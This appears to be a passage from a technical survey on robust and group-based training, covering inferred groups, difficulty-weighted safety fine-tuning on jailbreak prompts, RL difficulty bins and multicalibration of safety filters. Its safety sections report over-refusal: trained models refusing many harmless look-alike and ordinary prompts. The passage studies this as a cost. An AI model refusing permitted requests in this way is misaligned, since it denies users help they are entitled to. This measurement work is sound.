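Most of the partitions so far require someone to name an attribute, such as dialect or harm category, and label the data with it. Labeling costs money, and the attribute that matters may be one nobody has considered. Several methods therefore infer groups from the model's behavior, usually by looking for examples on which it does badly. In safety training, a simple version scores each prompt by how often the model's responses to it are harmful.

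### Groups from clusters and errors

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, give a medical example of an unknown group. They trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. The chance that it ranked a malignant image above a benign one was 0.957 overall, but 48 percent of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch that made them easy to recognize. For benign images of lesions that had required a biopsy, the chance was only 0.875. Their clustering method separated out the biopsy cases in 70 percent of its runs, without any labels for them.

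The GEORGE method first trains a classifier to minimize average loss and records its internal activations for each example. It then clusters the examples within each class and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. The reasoning is that a classifier can do worse on one part of a class only if it represents that part differently, so the difference should be visible in the activations.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) divided the training data by a classifier's errors instead of by clusters. They trained a classifier to minimize average loss, collected the training examples it misclassified, and trained a second classifier on the same data with those examples repeated many times. The first classifier has to be stopped early or strongly regularized, because a classifier that has memorized its training data makes no errors on it. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

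| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice works because the first model's errors contain many examples from neglected groups. On CivilComments, the group with the lowest accuracy makes up 0.9 percent of the training data but 7.8 percent of the errors, and the errors include 96.9 percent of that group. The particular examples that get extra weight matter much less. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified bird photograph with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

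Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, also start from a trained classifier. Their method, EIIL, looks for two groups in which the same prediction means different things. If $h$ is the classifier's output and $y$ the label, it tries to violate the condition

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid h,\ \text{group 1}]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid h,\ \text{group 2}]$$

as strongly as possible. Suppose the classifier gives 100 comments a toxicity score of 0.9, and 90 of them are toxic. If the 90 go in one group and the other ten in the second, a score of 0.9 always means "toxic" in the first group and never does in the second. Doing this at every score can produce one group of correct predictions and one of errors, which is what happened on CivilComments. Group DRO with these two groups raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6 to 67.0 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for group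 DRO with true group labels.

### The labels that remain

Just Train Twice and EIIL need no group labels in the training data, but in these experiments both used labeled validation data to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. A small labeled set may be enough, since Just Train Twice reached 86.9 percent on Waterbirds with 119 labeled validation images, but someone still has to know which attribute to label.

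GEORGE uses no group labels, even for validation, and selects the model with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. On CelebA, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.3 to 53.7 percent, while group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3 percent. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88 percent of them, but only 14 percent of the images in it showed blond men.

When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate pretrained image model, 93 percent of the images in the best-matching cluster were blond men, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3 percent. The same features gave worse results on the other datasets, and they left automating the choice between the two kinds of features to future work. Without labels, a developer would have trouble knowing which clusters to use.

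### Why the data cannot determine the groups

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that this difficulty affects any method that uses only inputs and labels. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label stays the same in every group, and spurious if the relation changes. No such method can generally tell which features are which, because another process with different invariant features could have produced exactly the same data.

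Their example has two features, which can be the shape and color of a handwritten digit. The table applies their probabilities to 2,000 examples, split into two equal groups. Shape is the invariant feature in world A, and color is the invariant feature in world B.

| Features that match the label | Whole dataset | A, group 1 | A, group 2 | B, group 1 | B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,275 | 600 | 675 | 680 | 595 |
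| Shape only | 225 | 150 | 75 | 120 | 105 |
| Color only | 425 | 200 | 225 | 170 | 255 |
| Neither | 75 | 50 | 25 | 30 | 45 |

In world A, shape matches the label for 750 of the 1,000 examples in each group, while color matches it for 800 in one group and 900 in the other. In world B, color matches the label for 850 examples in each group, while shape matches it for 800 in one group and 700 in the other. An algorithm given only the whole dataset cannot distinguish the two worlds.

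Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on images built in both ways, with test images in which the spurious feature usually pointed to the wrong answer. EIIL's accuracy was 67.2 percent when shape was the invariant feature and 17.8 percent when color was, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A method given the true groups scored 66.4 and 84.7 percent, respectively. EIIL assumes that the original classifier relies mainly on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues had already found that their method fails when the classifier relies on the invariant feature from the start.

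Safety data could contain the same ambiguity. If harmful prompts in a training set often combine dangerous content with a role-play frame, either feature predicts the label. Developers know that the content is what matters, but not from the data. Lin and colleagues propose inferring groups from additional information, such as when or where each example was recorded. For prompts, this might be the date or source website.

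### Training on the prompts that fail most often

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) applied inferred difficulty directly to refusals. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they were about to train. Three guard models judged by majority vote whether each response was harmful. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its responses judged harmful.

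For Llama-3-8B, 2,607 of the prompts never produced a harmful response and five always did. Gupta and colleagues set both groups aside, which left 2,388 prompts. For each of these, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe responses as the training target. They then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. The hardest half includes even prompts on which the model failed only 6 times in 64.

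Two further versions alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which also have role-play or hypothetical framings but ask for something innocent. The targets for the look-alikes were responses in which the model had helped. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak's test prompts and over-refusal on its harmless look-alikes.

| Training data | 8B, attack success | 8B, over-refusal | 3B, attack success | 3B, over-refusal |
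|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the look-alikes, it made little difference which half the model trained on. Both versions learned to refuse nearly anything that resembled a jailbreak, and the 8B model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless prompts also rose from 4.5 percent to more than 30 percent. Adding harmless prompts had a much larger effect than selecting hard prompts.

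With the look-alikes, selecting the hardest half lowered the 8B model's attack success rate by 2.8 points but raised over-refusal by 19 points. If a service received equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, it would refuse about seven more harmless requests for each harmful response it avoided. Most services receive more harmless requests than harmful ones, so their ratio would be worse.

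Training on the hardest half may simply have made the model more cautious. We can check this by comparing the model trained on the hardest half with look-alikes to a random mixture of two other models in the table. If a developer randomly sent 58 percent of prompts to the model trained on the random half alone, and the rest to the model trained on the random half with look-alikes, attack success would be 5.1 percent and over-refusal about 58 percent. The hardest half with look-alikes had the same attack success rate but only 49 percent over-refusal, so selecting the hardest half did more than make the model more cautious. But Gupta and colleagues used a single random seed, and a random half with fewer look-alikes might have done as well.

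Training on the selected prompts used ordinary average loss, and the reported results are averages, so the experiment does not test a worst-group objective. It also does not show how often the trained models still failed on the hardest prompts.

### When there is no success to learn from

Gupta and colleagues dropped the five prompts that always failed because the model had produced no safe response to use as a target. Leaving out five of 5,000 prompts matters little, but the same rule could remove a whole group in a language or script where the model almost never refuses. Even a prompt with a true failure rate of 99 percent has a 53 percent chance of producing 64 harmful responses in a row. The researchers suggest having a stronger model write a safe response and the trained model rephrase it.

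Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that DR-IRL uses with its own difficulty scaling, every advantage is zero if all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, so the prompt teaches the model nothing about which response is better. With a success probability $p$ and $n$ responses, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

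$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

If four responses are sampled independently and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 88 percent at $p=0.5$ and 4 percent at $p=0.01$. Giving a prompt more weight does not help if every response to it fails.

This is one reason to prefer prompts of moderate difficulty. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters to recognize and refuse harmful requests. They defined a prompt's difficulty $d$ as 1 minus its average reward, discarded the easiest prompts, and sampled the rest with probability proportional to

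$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $d^*$ is a target difficulty that depends on the size of the model and $s$ controls the spread. With $d^*=0.5$ and $s=0.15$, for example, a prompt with difficulty 0.8 would have about 14 percent of the chance of one at 0.5, and a prompt with difficulty 1 less than half a percent.

In their test, training converged with this selection but not with randomly sampled prompts. They did not compare it with selecting the hardest prompts, so the result does not show which kind of difficulty is best. As in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, harmless prompts were important. Adding them to the training data reduced average over-refusal from 47.7 to 22.3 percent, while the average safety score fell from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. The method optimizes average reward on the selected data and does not track a worst group.

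### Difficulty bins that change during training

A prompt that is hard at the start of training may be easy later. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore update the groups as the model learns. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

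For each problem, the algorithm records whether at least one of eight responses is correct, a measure called pass@8. It averages this over recent attempts and assigns the problem to one of ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. A problem changes bins only when its average passes the boundary by a set margin, because otherwise a problem near a boundary could switch back and forth by chance. With a margin of 3 points, a problem in the 20-to-30-percent bin would move up only above 33 percent, and would return only below 27 percent.

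Panaganti and colleagues tested two ways to use the bins, which they call adversaries because each is modeled as an opponent of the learner in a game. The prompt adversary keeps a running score for each bin,

$$S_b\leftarrow(1-\beta)S_b+\beta\,\bar\ell_b,$$

where $\bar\ell_b$ is the bin's current mean loss and $\beta$ controls how quickly old losses fade. It then multiplies the advantages of every problem in the bin by $\exp(\eta S_b)$, up to a cap. Using the mean loss prevents a bin from getting a high score just because it holds many problems.

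In ordinary group DRO, weights build up over many steps. Here they depend only on recent losses, so a bin whose loss stays 0.5 above another's settles at about 1.6 times its weight when $\eta=1$. In its idealized form, this minimizes a smooth version of the worst-group loss,

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B}\exp(\eta L_b),$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $(\log B)/\eta$. With ten bins and $\eta=10$, the excess is at most 0.23.

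The rollout adversary changes how many responses the model writes for each problem, keeping the average at four, without changing the weights. More responses make a noisy training signal more reliable. If $v_b$ is the variance of the signal from one response in bin $b$, the best number of responses is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, that is two responses per problem in the first and six in the second. After averaging over responses, the mean variance across the bins is 1.0, compared with 1.25 when both bins get four.

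The table gives average pass@8 on the test problems, in percent.

| Model | Ordinary training | Prompt adversary | Rollout adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are relative gains of 9 to 13 percent for each adversary used alone. They may be somewhat overstated because the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run. The scores are also averages, but in a smaller test on the MATH benchmark with the prompt adversary, the share of problems solved at the first attempt in the worst group rose from 33.9 to 39.6 percent.

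Changing the groups during training does not always help. When Liu and colleagues recomputed Just Train Twice's error set every 10 or 20 passes through the Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1 and 72.1 percent, respectively. Recomputing it every 50 passes gave 88.6 percent, slightly better than never recomputing it. The averaging and margin that Panaganti and colleagues use may protect their bins from the same instability.

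### Applying the bins to safety

This method hasn't been tested on refusals, and parts of it would need to change. Pass@8 counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight responses is correct. If a model gives harmful responses to a prompt half the time, at least one of eight responses will be safe 99.6 percent of the time, so the prompt would land in the easiest bin. A developer would have to sort prompts by the share of responses that are harmful, or by whether any of the eight is harmful.

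For much of training, the prompt adversary also gave more weight to bins that were easier than the average problem, rather than concentrating on unsolved problems. Panaganti and colleagues describe these bins as the frontier of what the model can learn. Easier bins can get more weight because the loss in the score $S_b$ is the reinforcement learning objective, not the share of wrong answers. When every response to a problem fails, the advantages are zero, and the loss consists only of a penalty for departing from the original model. In safety training, the same rule could give little weight to prompts that the model always answers harmfully.

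Bins based on failure rates also change the meaning of a worst-group guarantee. Suppose the worst bin contains all prompts with a failure rate of at least 90 percent. Its failure rate stays at 90 percent or more until the bin is empty, whether it holds 1,000 prompts or one. A language group keeps the same prompts, so its failure rate falls as the model improves. For difficulty bins, the number of prompts in the worst bin is a more useful measure of progress.

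### Inferring groups within RLHF

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, had already inferred groups during preference training, including on harmful prompts. They trained Llama 2 7B with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. They added a classifier to the critic that divides the model's responses into two groups, choosing the division that makes the groups' average returns differ as much as possible. The language model learns to earn high returns while keeping this difference small:

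$$\max_\theta\ \bigl\{\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,R_2)\bigr\},$$

where $R$ is the return and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the groups' averages. The classifier and the language model train in alternation.

The method also adjusts the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. It multiplies the penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the better group, so the model has more freedom to change where its returns are low.

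On harmful prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new model's response 40.4 percent of the time, preferred the response from PPO with a fixed penalty 25.9 percent of the time, and called the rest ties. Human judges gave similar results. Most of the advantage came from the groups, since a model trained with the adjustable penalty alone won 31.1 percent of comparisons and lost 30.1 percent. The full method did no better than direct preference optimization, a simpler method, winning 29.6 percent of comparisons and losing 29.5 percent. Win rates do not measure how often either model gave harmful help or refused harmless requests.

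The gap between groups can shrink without the worse group improving. Suppose two equal groups have returns of 8 and 4. Their mean is 6 and their variance is 4, so with $\beta=1$ the objective equals 2. If the better group's return falls to 5, the mean is 4.5, the variance is 0.25 and the objective rises to 4.25. The two cases would be equal under worst-group training, because the lower return is 4 in both.

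Loosening the penalty on difficult responses is also risky. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If a group has low returns because the reward model misjudges its refusals, a looser penalty would make it easier for the language model to learn the reward model's error.

### What a high failure rate can mean

All these methods treat difficulty as a sign that the model needs more training on an example. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish between poor performance caused by imbalance, which extra weight for small groups can correct, and poor performance caused by inherent hardness, where no model could do better. The skin lesions that required a biopsy may be inherently hard, since group DRO with the true groups left the score at 0.875, the same as average-loss training. A language that a small model cannot write is a similar case,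 though a larger model might succeed.

A prompt may also look difficult because the right response is unclear. In the earlier example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock, suppose each of three guard models has a 20 percent chance of classifying a given response as harmful. If their judgments are independent, at least two will do so 10.4 percent of the time, which is enough to put the prompt in the hardest half of Gupta and colleagues' data for the 8B model. Training on many such prompts would teach the model the most cautious reading of each, which could explain part of the higher over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the easier prompts in the random half teach the model to make finer distinctions.

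Random errors by the judges distort this selection less. If a majority of the judges wrongly calls 2 percent of safe responses harmful, a prompt that the model always handles safely has a 73 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 64 responses, so it would usually enter the pool. But it has only about a 0.2 percent chance of the six false alarms needed to reach the hardest half. Sampling many responses therefore removes much of the noise that makes outliers a problem for objectives based on single examples. It does not correct systematic errors. A penalty on the word "dangerous", for example, could place a prompt among the hardest in the dataset even if the model always refuses it carefully.

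Comparing models can help separate these cases. If a stronger model responds safely to a prompt, the weaker model probably has a real weakness or has reached the limit of its ability. If every model appears to fail, the prompt or the judge is worth checking. The most difficult prompts may also be few enough to read. In Gupta and colleagues' data for the 8B model, only 115 of 2,388 prompts had a failure rate of 80 percent or more. A person could inspect these in a day or two, remove the judges' mistakes, and label the rest by language, phrasing or subject to see whether the failures share an attribute.

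## Small and overlapping groups

SORRY-Bench has only ten prompts for each of its 880 combinations of harm category and phrasing. Groups this narrow can reveal failures that an average over a broader group would hide, but ten prompts are too few to measure a failure rate.

### How many prompts a cell needs

A model with failure rate $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ independent prompts without a failure. If it does get through them, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

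$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model passes all ten prompts in a group, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26 percent. GPT-4o's perfect score on explicit sexual content in the tests by Xie and colleagues is therefore compatible with a 26 percent failure rate on similar requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, a developer needs 299 prompts with no failures.

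Each such bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so with 880 cells, as many as 44 bounds could be wrong on average. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of groups. The table shows how many prompts it takes to establish a failure rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence in all the groups at once.

| Groups | Prompts per group | Total prompts |
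|---|---|---|
| One group | 299 | 299 |
| 44 harm categories | 675 | 29,700 |
| 44 categories and 20 phrasings, separately | at least 712 | 31,328 |
| 880 cells | 973 | 856,240 |

The correction only about triples the number of prompts per group. The last row's total is high mostly because every cell needs its own prompts. In the third row, each prompt counts toward both a category and a phrasing, so tracking phrasings as well adds few prompts.

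Even these totals are optimistic, because they assume the model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent in every cell would be well within the limit, but it would fail about 856 times in the largest test, and about 62 percent of the cells would have at least one failure. To pass such a model, a developer would need more prompts per cell and a rule that allows a few failures.

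The prompts also have to be independent. SORRY-Bench rewords the same 440 requests, so the 200 reworded prompts in a category contain only ten different requests. Paraphrasing those ten requests a thousand times would provide little evidence of how the model handles other requests in the category.

### The worst of many measurements

When groups are small, the lowest measured refusal rate is usually lower than any group's true rate. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful prompts in each of 44 categories, and a developer tests it on ten prompts per category. There is about a 96 percent chance that at least one category will have a measured refusal rate of 70 percent or less. The lowest measured rate would average about 65 percent with ten prompts per category, 83 percent with 100 and 88 percent with 1,000.

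Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of the differences between groups are biased upward in this way, including the gap between the best and the worst group. For the variance between $K$ groups, the bias has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the sampling variance of the measured rate in group $k$. With ten prompts and a refusal rate of 90 percent, $\sigma_k^2$ is $0.9\times0.1/10=0.009$. Categories with identical true rates would therefore seem to differ by a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

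A developer can estimate this bias and subtract it. But confidence intervals for the result usually come from the bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random resamples of the data and so adds sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues' estimator corrects for both the original bias and this added noise. On a dataset about income, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups in a model's performance, while the corrected one did not. The estimator measures how much the groups differ overall but does not identify the group with the worst performance.

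An ordinary confidence interval for the worst group is also unreliable. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) explains that such intervals lose their stated coverage when someone reports a group because its result was extreme. In the example with 44 identical categories, there is a 43 percent chance that some category has four or more failures in ten prompts. The ordinary 95 percent interval for four failures runs from 12 to 74 percent, which excludes the true rate of 10 percent. The interval for the worst category would therefore be wrong 43 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A Bonferroni correction would widen the interval for four failures to about 4 to 87 percent, too wide to be of much use.

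Some statisticians reduce the noise by pulling each group's estimate toward the overall average. The resulting intervals can contain the true rate for 95 percent of groups on average, but far less often for a group whose true rate is unlike the others, which is the kind of group a safety test is meant to find. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) derives an interval that remains valid for the group with the most extreme measurement and also covers the most extreme true value, even if that value belongs to another group. A simpler remedy is to pick the worst group using half of the prompts and measure its failure rate on the other half.

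Selection can also make results look too good. In most SORRY-Bench categories, at least one of the 56 models refused all ten prompts. If every model had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing each prompt in a category, the chance that at least one would refuse all ten would be 99.8 percent.

In training, group DRO can amplify the same noise. Suppose a model would fail on 10 percent of new prompts in each of two categories, but by chance fails on four of ten training prompts in the first and one of ten in the second. With a step size of 0.1 and unchanged failure rates, 50 updates give the first category $\exp(0.1\times50\times0.3)\approx4.5$ times the weight of the second. More passes over the data do not average out the error, because they reuse the same prompts.

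### Fairness gerrymandering

Tracking languages and phrasings as separate, overlapping groups requires far fewer prompts than tracking every combination, but it can miss failures that occur only in certain combinations. In this invented example, the four cells are equally large and the figures are refusal rates on harmful prompts.

| | Direct request | Role-play | Both phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
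| English | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Swahili | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Both languages | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Both languages and both phrasings have a refusal rate of 90 percent, so group DRO with these four groups would not favor any of them. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts for advantage, although it can also arise by accident. Their example is a classifier that accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but accepts only black men and white women.

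Larger grids can hide worse failures. Suppose a model answers every harmful prompt in 44 of the 880 cells, one in each harm category, and refuses everything else. If those cells are spread evenly over the phrasings, with two or three in each, the model still refuses 95 percent of the prompts in every category and at least 93 percent in every phrasing.

Kearns and colleagues' remedy covers every group that a chosen class of rules can define from a list of attributes, such as "in Swahili and role-play". Applied to harmful prompts, their condition is

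$$a_g\,\lvert F_g-F\rvert\le\gamma\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where $a_g$ is the group's share of the harmful prompts, $F_g$ its failure rate, $F$ the overall failure rate and $\gamma$ a tolerance. In the two-by-two example, each cell has a share of 0.25 and differs from the average by 0.10, so the product is 0.025. With $\gamma=0.01$, the model violates the condition. But a cell that makes up 1/880 of the prompts can never have a product above 0.0011, even if the model fails on all of them. Kearns and colleagues included the share deliberately, because nobody can measure the failure rate of a tiny group accurately.

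The condition also requires equal failure rates rather than low ones. A model that answered half of the harmful prompts in every group would satisfy it.

A worst-case guarantee cannot cover every possible group of prompts, because for any imperfect model, one of those groups is the set of prompts on which it fails. The rules that define groups therefore have to be simple, but even simple rules can define a vast number of groups. If a rule can require, exclude or ignore each of 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.5 billion possible rules.

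An auditor can avoid checking every group separately by training a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the attributes. If the predictions are better than chance, the rule behind them identifies a group that the first model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding such groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm must do slightly better than guessing whenever some rule in a given class can. Under complexity assumptions that were standard in 2017, no fast algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work on real data, but they can miss a group.

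Training then becomes a game in which an auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and a learner adjusts the classifier to reduce it. Group DRO has a similar structure, but it stores a weight for every group, which is impossible when there are billions of groups. Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a dataset about crime in American communities, with groups defined by linear rules over 18 attributes. The method approximately equalized false positive rates while keeping the classifier useful. For a safety filter, the false positive rate would be the share of harmless prompts that it blocks.

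### Multicalibration

Many safety filters output a probability instead of a decision. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a guarantee for such scores. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 20 percent of the responses with a score of 0.2 are harmful. It is multicalibrated if this is approximately true in every group of a chosen family, and the groups may overlap. With $f(x)$ as the score and $y=1$ for harmful responses, the condition is

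$$\bigl\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid f(x)=v,\ x\in S]-v\,\bigr\rvert\le\alpha$$

for every group $S$ and every score $v$, with an exception for scores that few members of a group receive.

The basic algorithm looks for a group and a score that violate the condition, replaces the score with the observed frequency, and repeats. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the process still ends because each correction lowers the mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero. The error falls by the share of the data affected times the square of the change in score. For example, moving the score of 10 percent of the responses from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the error by $0.1\times0.4^2=0.016$.

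In general, the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a faster method requires solving the same learning problem that Kearns and colleagues encountered. The amount of data needed depends more on the size of the groups than on their number. The bound is proportional to $\log|\mathcal C|/\gamma^{3/2}$, where $|\mathcal C|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is now the smallest group's share of the data. Going from 64 categories and phrasings to 880 cells multiplies $\log|\mathcal C|$ by only 1.6, but it reduces the smallest share from 1/44 to 1/880, which multiplies $1/\gamma^{3/2}$ by 89.

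Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor can have nearly as low a squared error as the best predictor in any chosen comparison set. But a well-calibrated filter can still be uninformative. If half of the Swahili prompts were harmful, a filter that scored each one 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated for Swahili but useless for deciding which to block. Adding narrower groups to the family, such as Swahili prompts about weapons, would expose this problem.

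### Calibrating safety filters by group

Evaluations of safety filters still tend to average calibration over whole benchmarks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average calibration error across seven benchmarks, which is 8.75 percent for its own guard model and 25.77 percent for Granite Guardian 3.0 2B. It also lists the errors for each benchmark, but a single benchmark can contain many languages and kinds of harm.

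*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) reports that a toxicity classifier trained on average loss had an overall calibration error of only 0.013, which hid significant miscalibration on every group of comments that mentioned an identity. Group DRO removed the disparity by making calibration poor everywhere, with an overall error of 0.118. This is probably because changing the group weights also changes how common toxic comments appear to be during training. If so, developers who use group DRO on a filter should recalibrate its scores afterward.

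*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) is the closest application of multicalibration to language-model safety. The study used 15,461 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and responses with human safety labels. Qwen3-8B first reasoned about whether each response was safe, and a separate call produced a probability. Fedorova and colleagues grouped the requests by meaning into overlapping topics, then corrected the probabilities without retraining the model.

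They also formed groups from the model's written reasoning. Another model answered 15 yes-or-no questions about that reasoning, such as whether it distinguished discussing a harmful activity from helping with it. The table gives results on 4,680 held-out examples. Topic error is the mean squared difference between the score and the observed frequency within a topic, and the last column includes its standard error.

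| Groups used for correction | Squared error of the scores | Mean topic error | Worst-topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 ± 0.056 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.017 |
| Reasoning | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 ± 0.037 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 ± 0.023 |

Before correction, the scores in the worst topic were off by about 74 percentage points, the square root of 0.552. Correcting by topic reduced this to about 26 points. Correcting by reasoning group alone also helped the worst topic considerably, although those groups contain no information about subject matter. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics improved the scores overall but may have made the worst topic worse. Its squared error rose from 0.068 to 0.106, but that increase is not much larger than the uncertainty, and both figures are the maximum of many noisy measurements.

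The reasoning groups are useful because errors can cancel within a topic. Fedorova and colleagues found a clear example when using the same method to predict whether Qwen3-8B had answered factual questions correctly. Among computer security answers with scores between 70 and 80 percent, the average score was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent were correct. But of these answers, only 50.0 percent were correct when the model's reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest.

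Their method corrects a filter's scores but does not change which requests a language model refuses. The developer still has to choose the score at which to block a response.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta wrote in *MCGrad* (2025) that multicalibration had found little use in industry. They attributed this to the need to specify groups by hand, the difficulty of running it on large datasets and the risk of worsening other measures of performance. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give small groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which includes a test on toxic comments with 13 identity groups, notes that a measure weighted by group size can stay low even when the error within a small group is large. For this reason, it also reports the worst group's calibration error without that weighting.

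### Multi-group learning

Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, ask for a single predictor that does nearly as well in each group as the best model for that group. For a comparison class $\mathcal H$ of models and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the predictor $h$ must satisfy

$$L_g(h)\le\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}L_g(h')+\epsilon$$

for every group above a minimum size. The minimum can come from a different model in each group, and the groups may overlap. It acts like the reference loss for a language that a model cannot write, since a group in which every model does badly does not count against the predictor. Unlike the worst-group objective, the condition also protects groups that are not the worst.

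If the groups do not overlap, a developer can use the best model for each. If they do, a prompt such as a Swahili role-play can belong to two groups whose best models might differ. Rothblum and Yona proved that a single predictor can always match the best model for every group if the best prediction for each example depends only on that example and not on the rest of its group. This condition holds for the ordinary error rate and squared error.

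This does not hold for the sum of the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate, which a safety developer might well want to minimize. Suppose ten ambiguous role-play prompts in Swahili look identical to the filter, and five of them are harmful. The table shows what refusing or answering all ten would add to each group's loss.

| Group | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Refuse all ten | Answer all ten |
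|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1,000 | 10 | 50 points | 0.5 points |
| Role-play | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 50 points |

Answering is much better for the Swahili group and refusing is much better for the role-play group, so no decision is close to the best for both. With the ordinary error rate, the groups don't conflict, because either choice causes five errors in each. Putting harmful and harmless prompts in separate groups would not help, because the best policy is to refuse everything in the harmful group and answer everything in the harmless one, and only a nearly perfect filter could match both.

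When a suitable predictor exists, the amount of data needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and of the number of models in the comparison class. It also grows as the smallest group shrinks. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because Rothblum and Yona's algorithm tests its predictor against every pairing of a group with a comparison model, which would be impractical for neural networks. They also caution that the guarantee depends on the chosen groups and comparison models. A developer could weaken it by deleting the attribute that identifies a neglected group, or by comparing the predictor only with models that do badly on that group.

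### Collecting data on demand

Group DRO normally uses a dataset that developers collected in advance. If they can collect more during training, they can protect many groups with much less data. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many examples a learner needs from $k$ groups to bring the worst-group loss within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable value, with probability $1-\delta$. Leaving out constant factors, their bound and the best earlier bound for a fixed dataset are

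$$\frac{\log|\mathcal H|+k\log(k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{k\log|\mathcal H|+k\log(k/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

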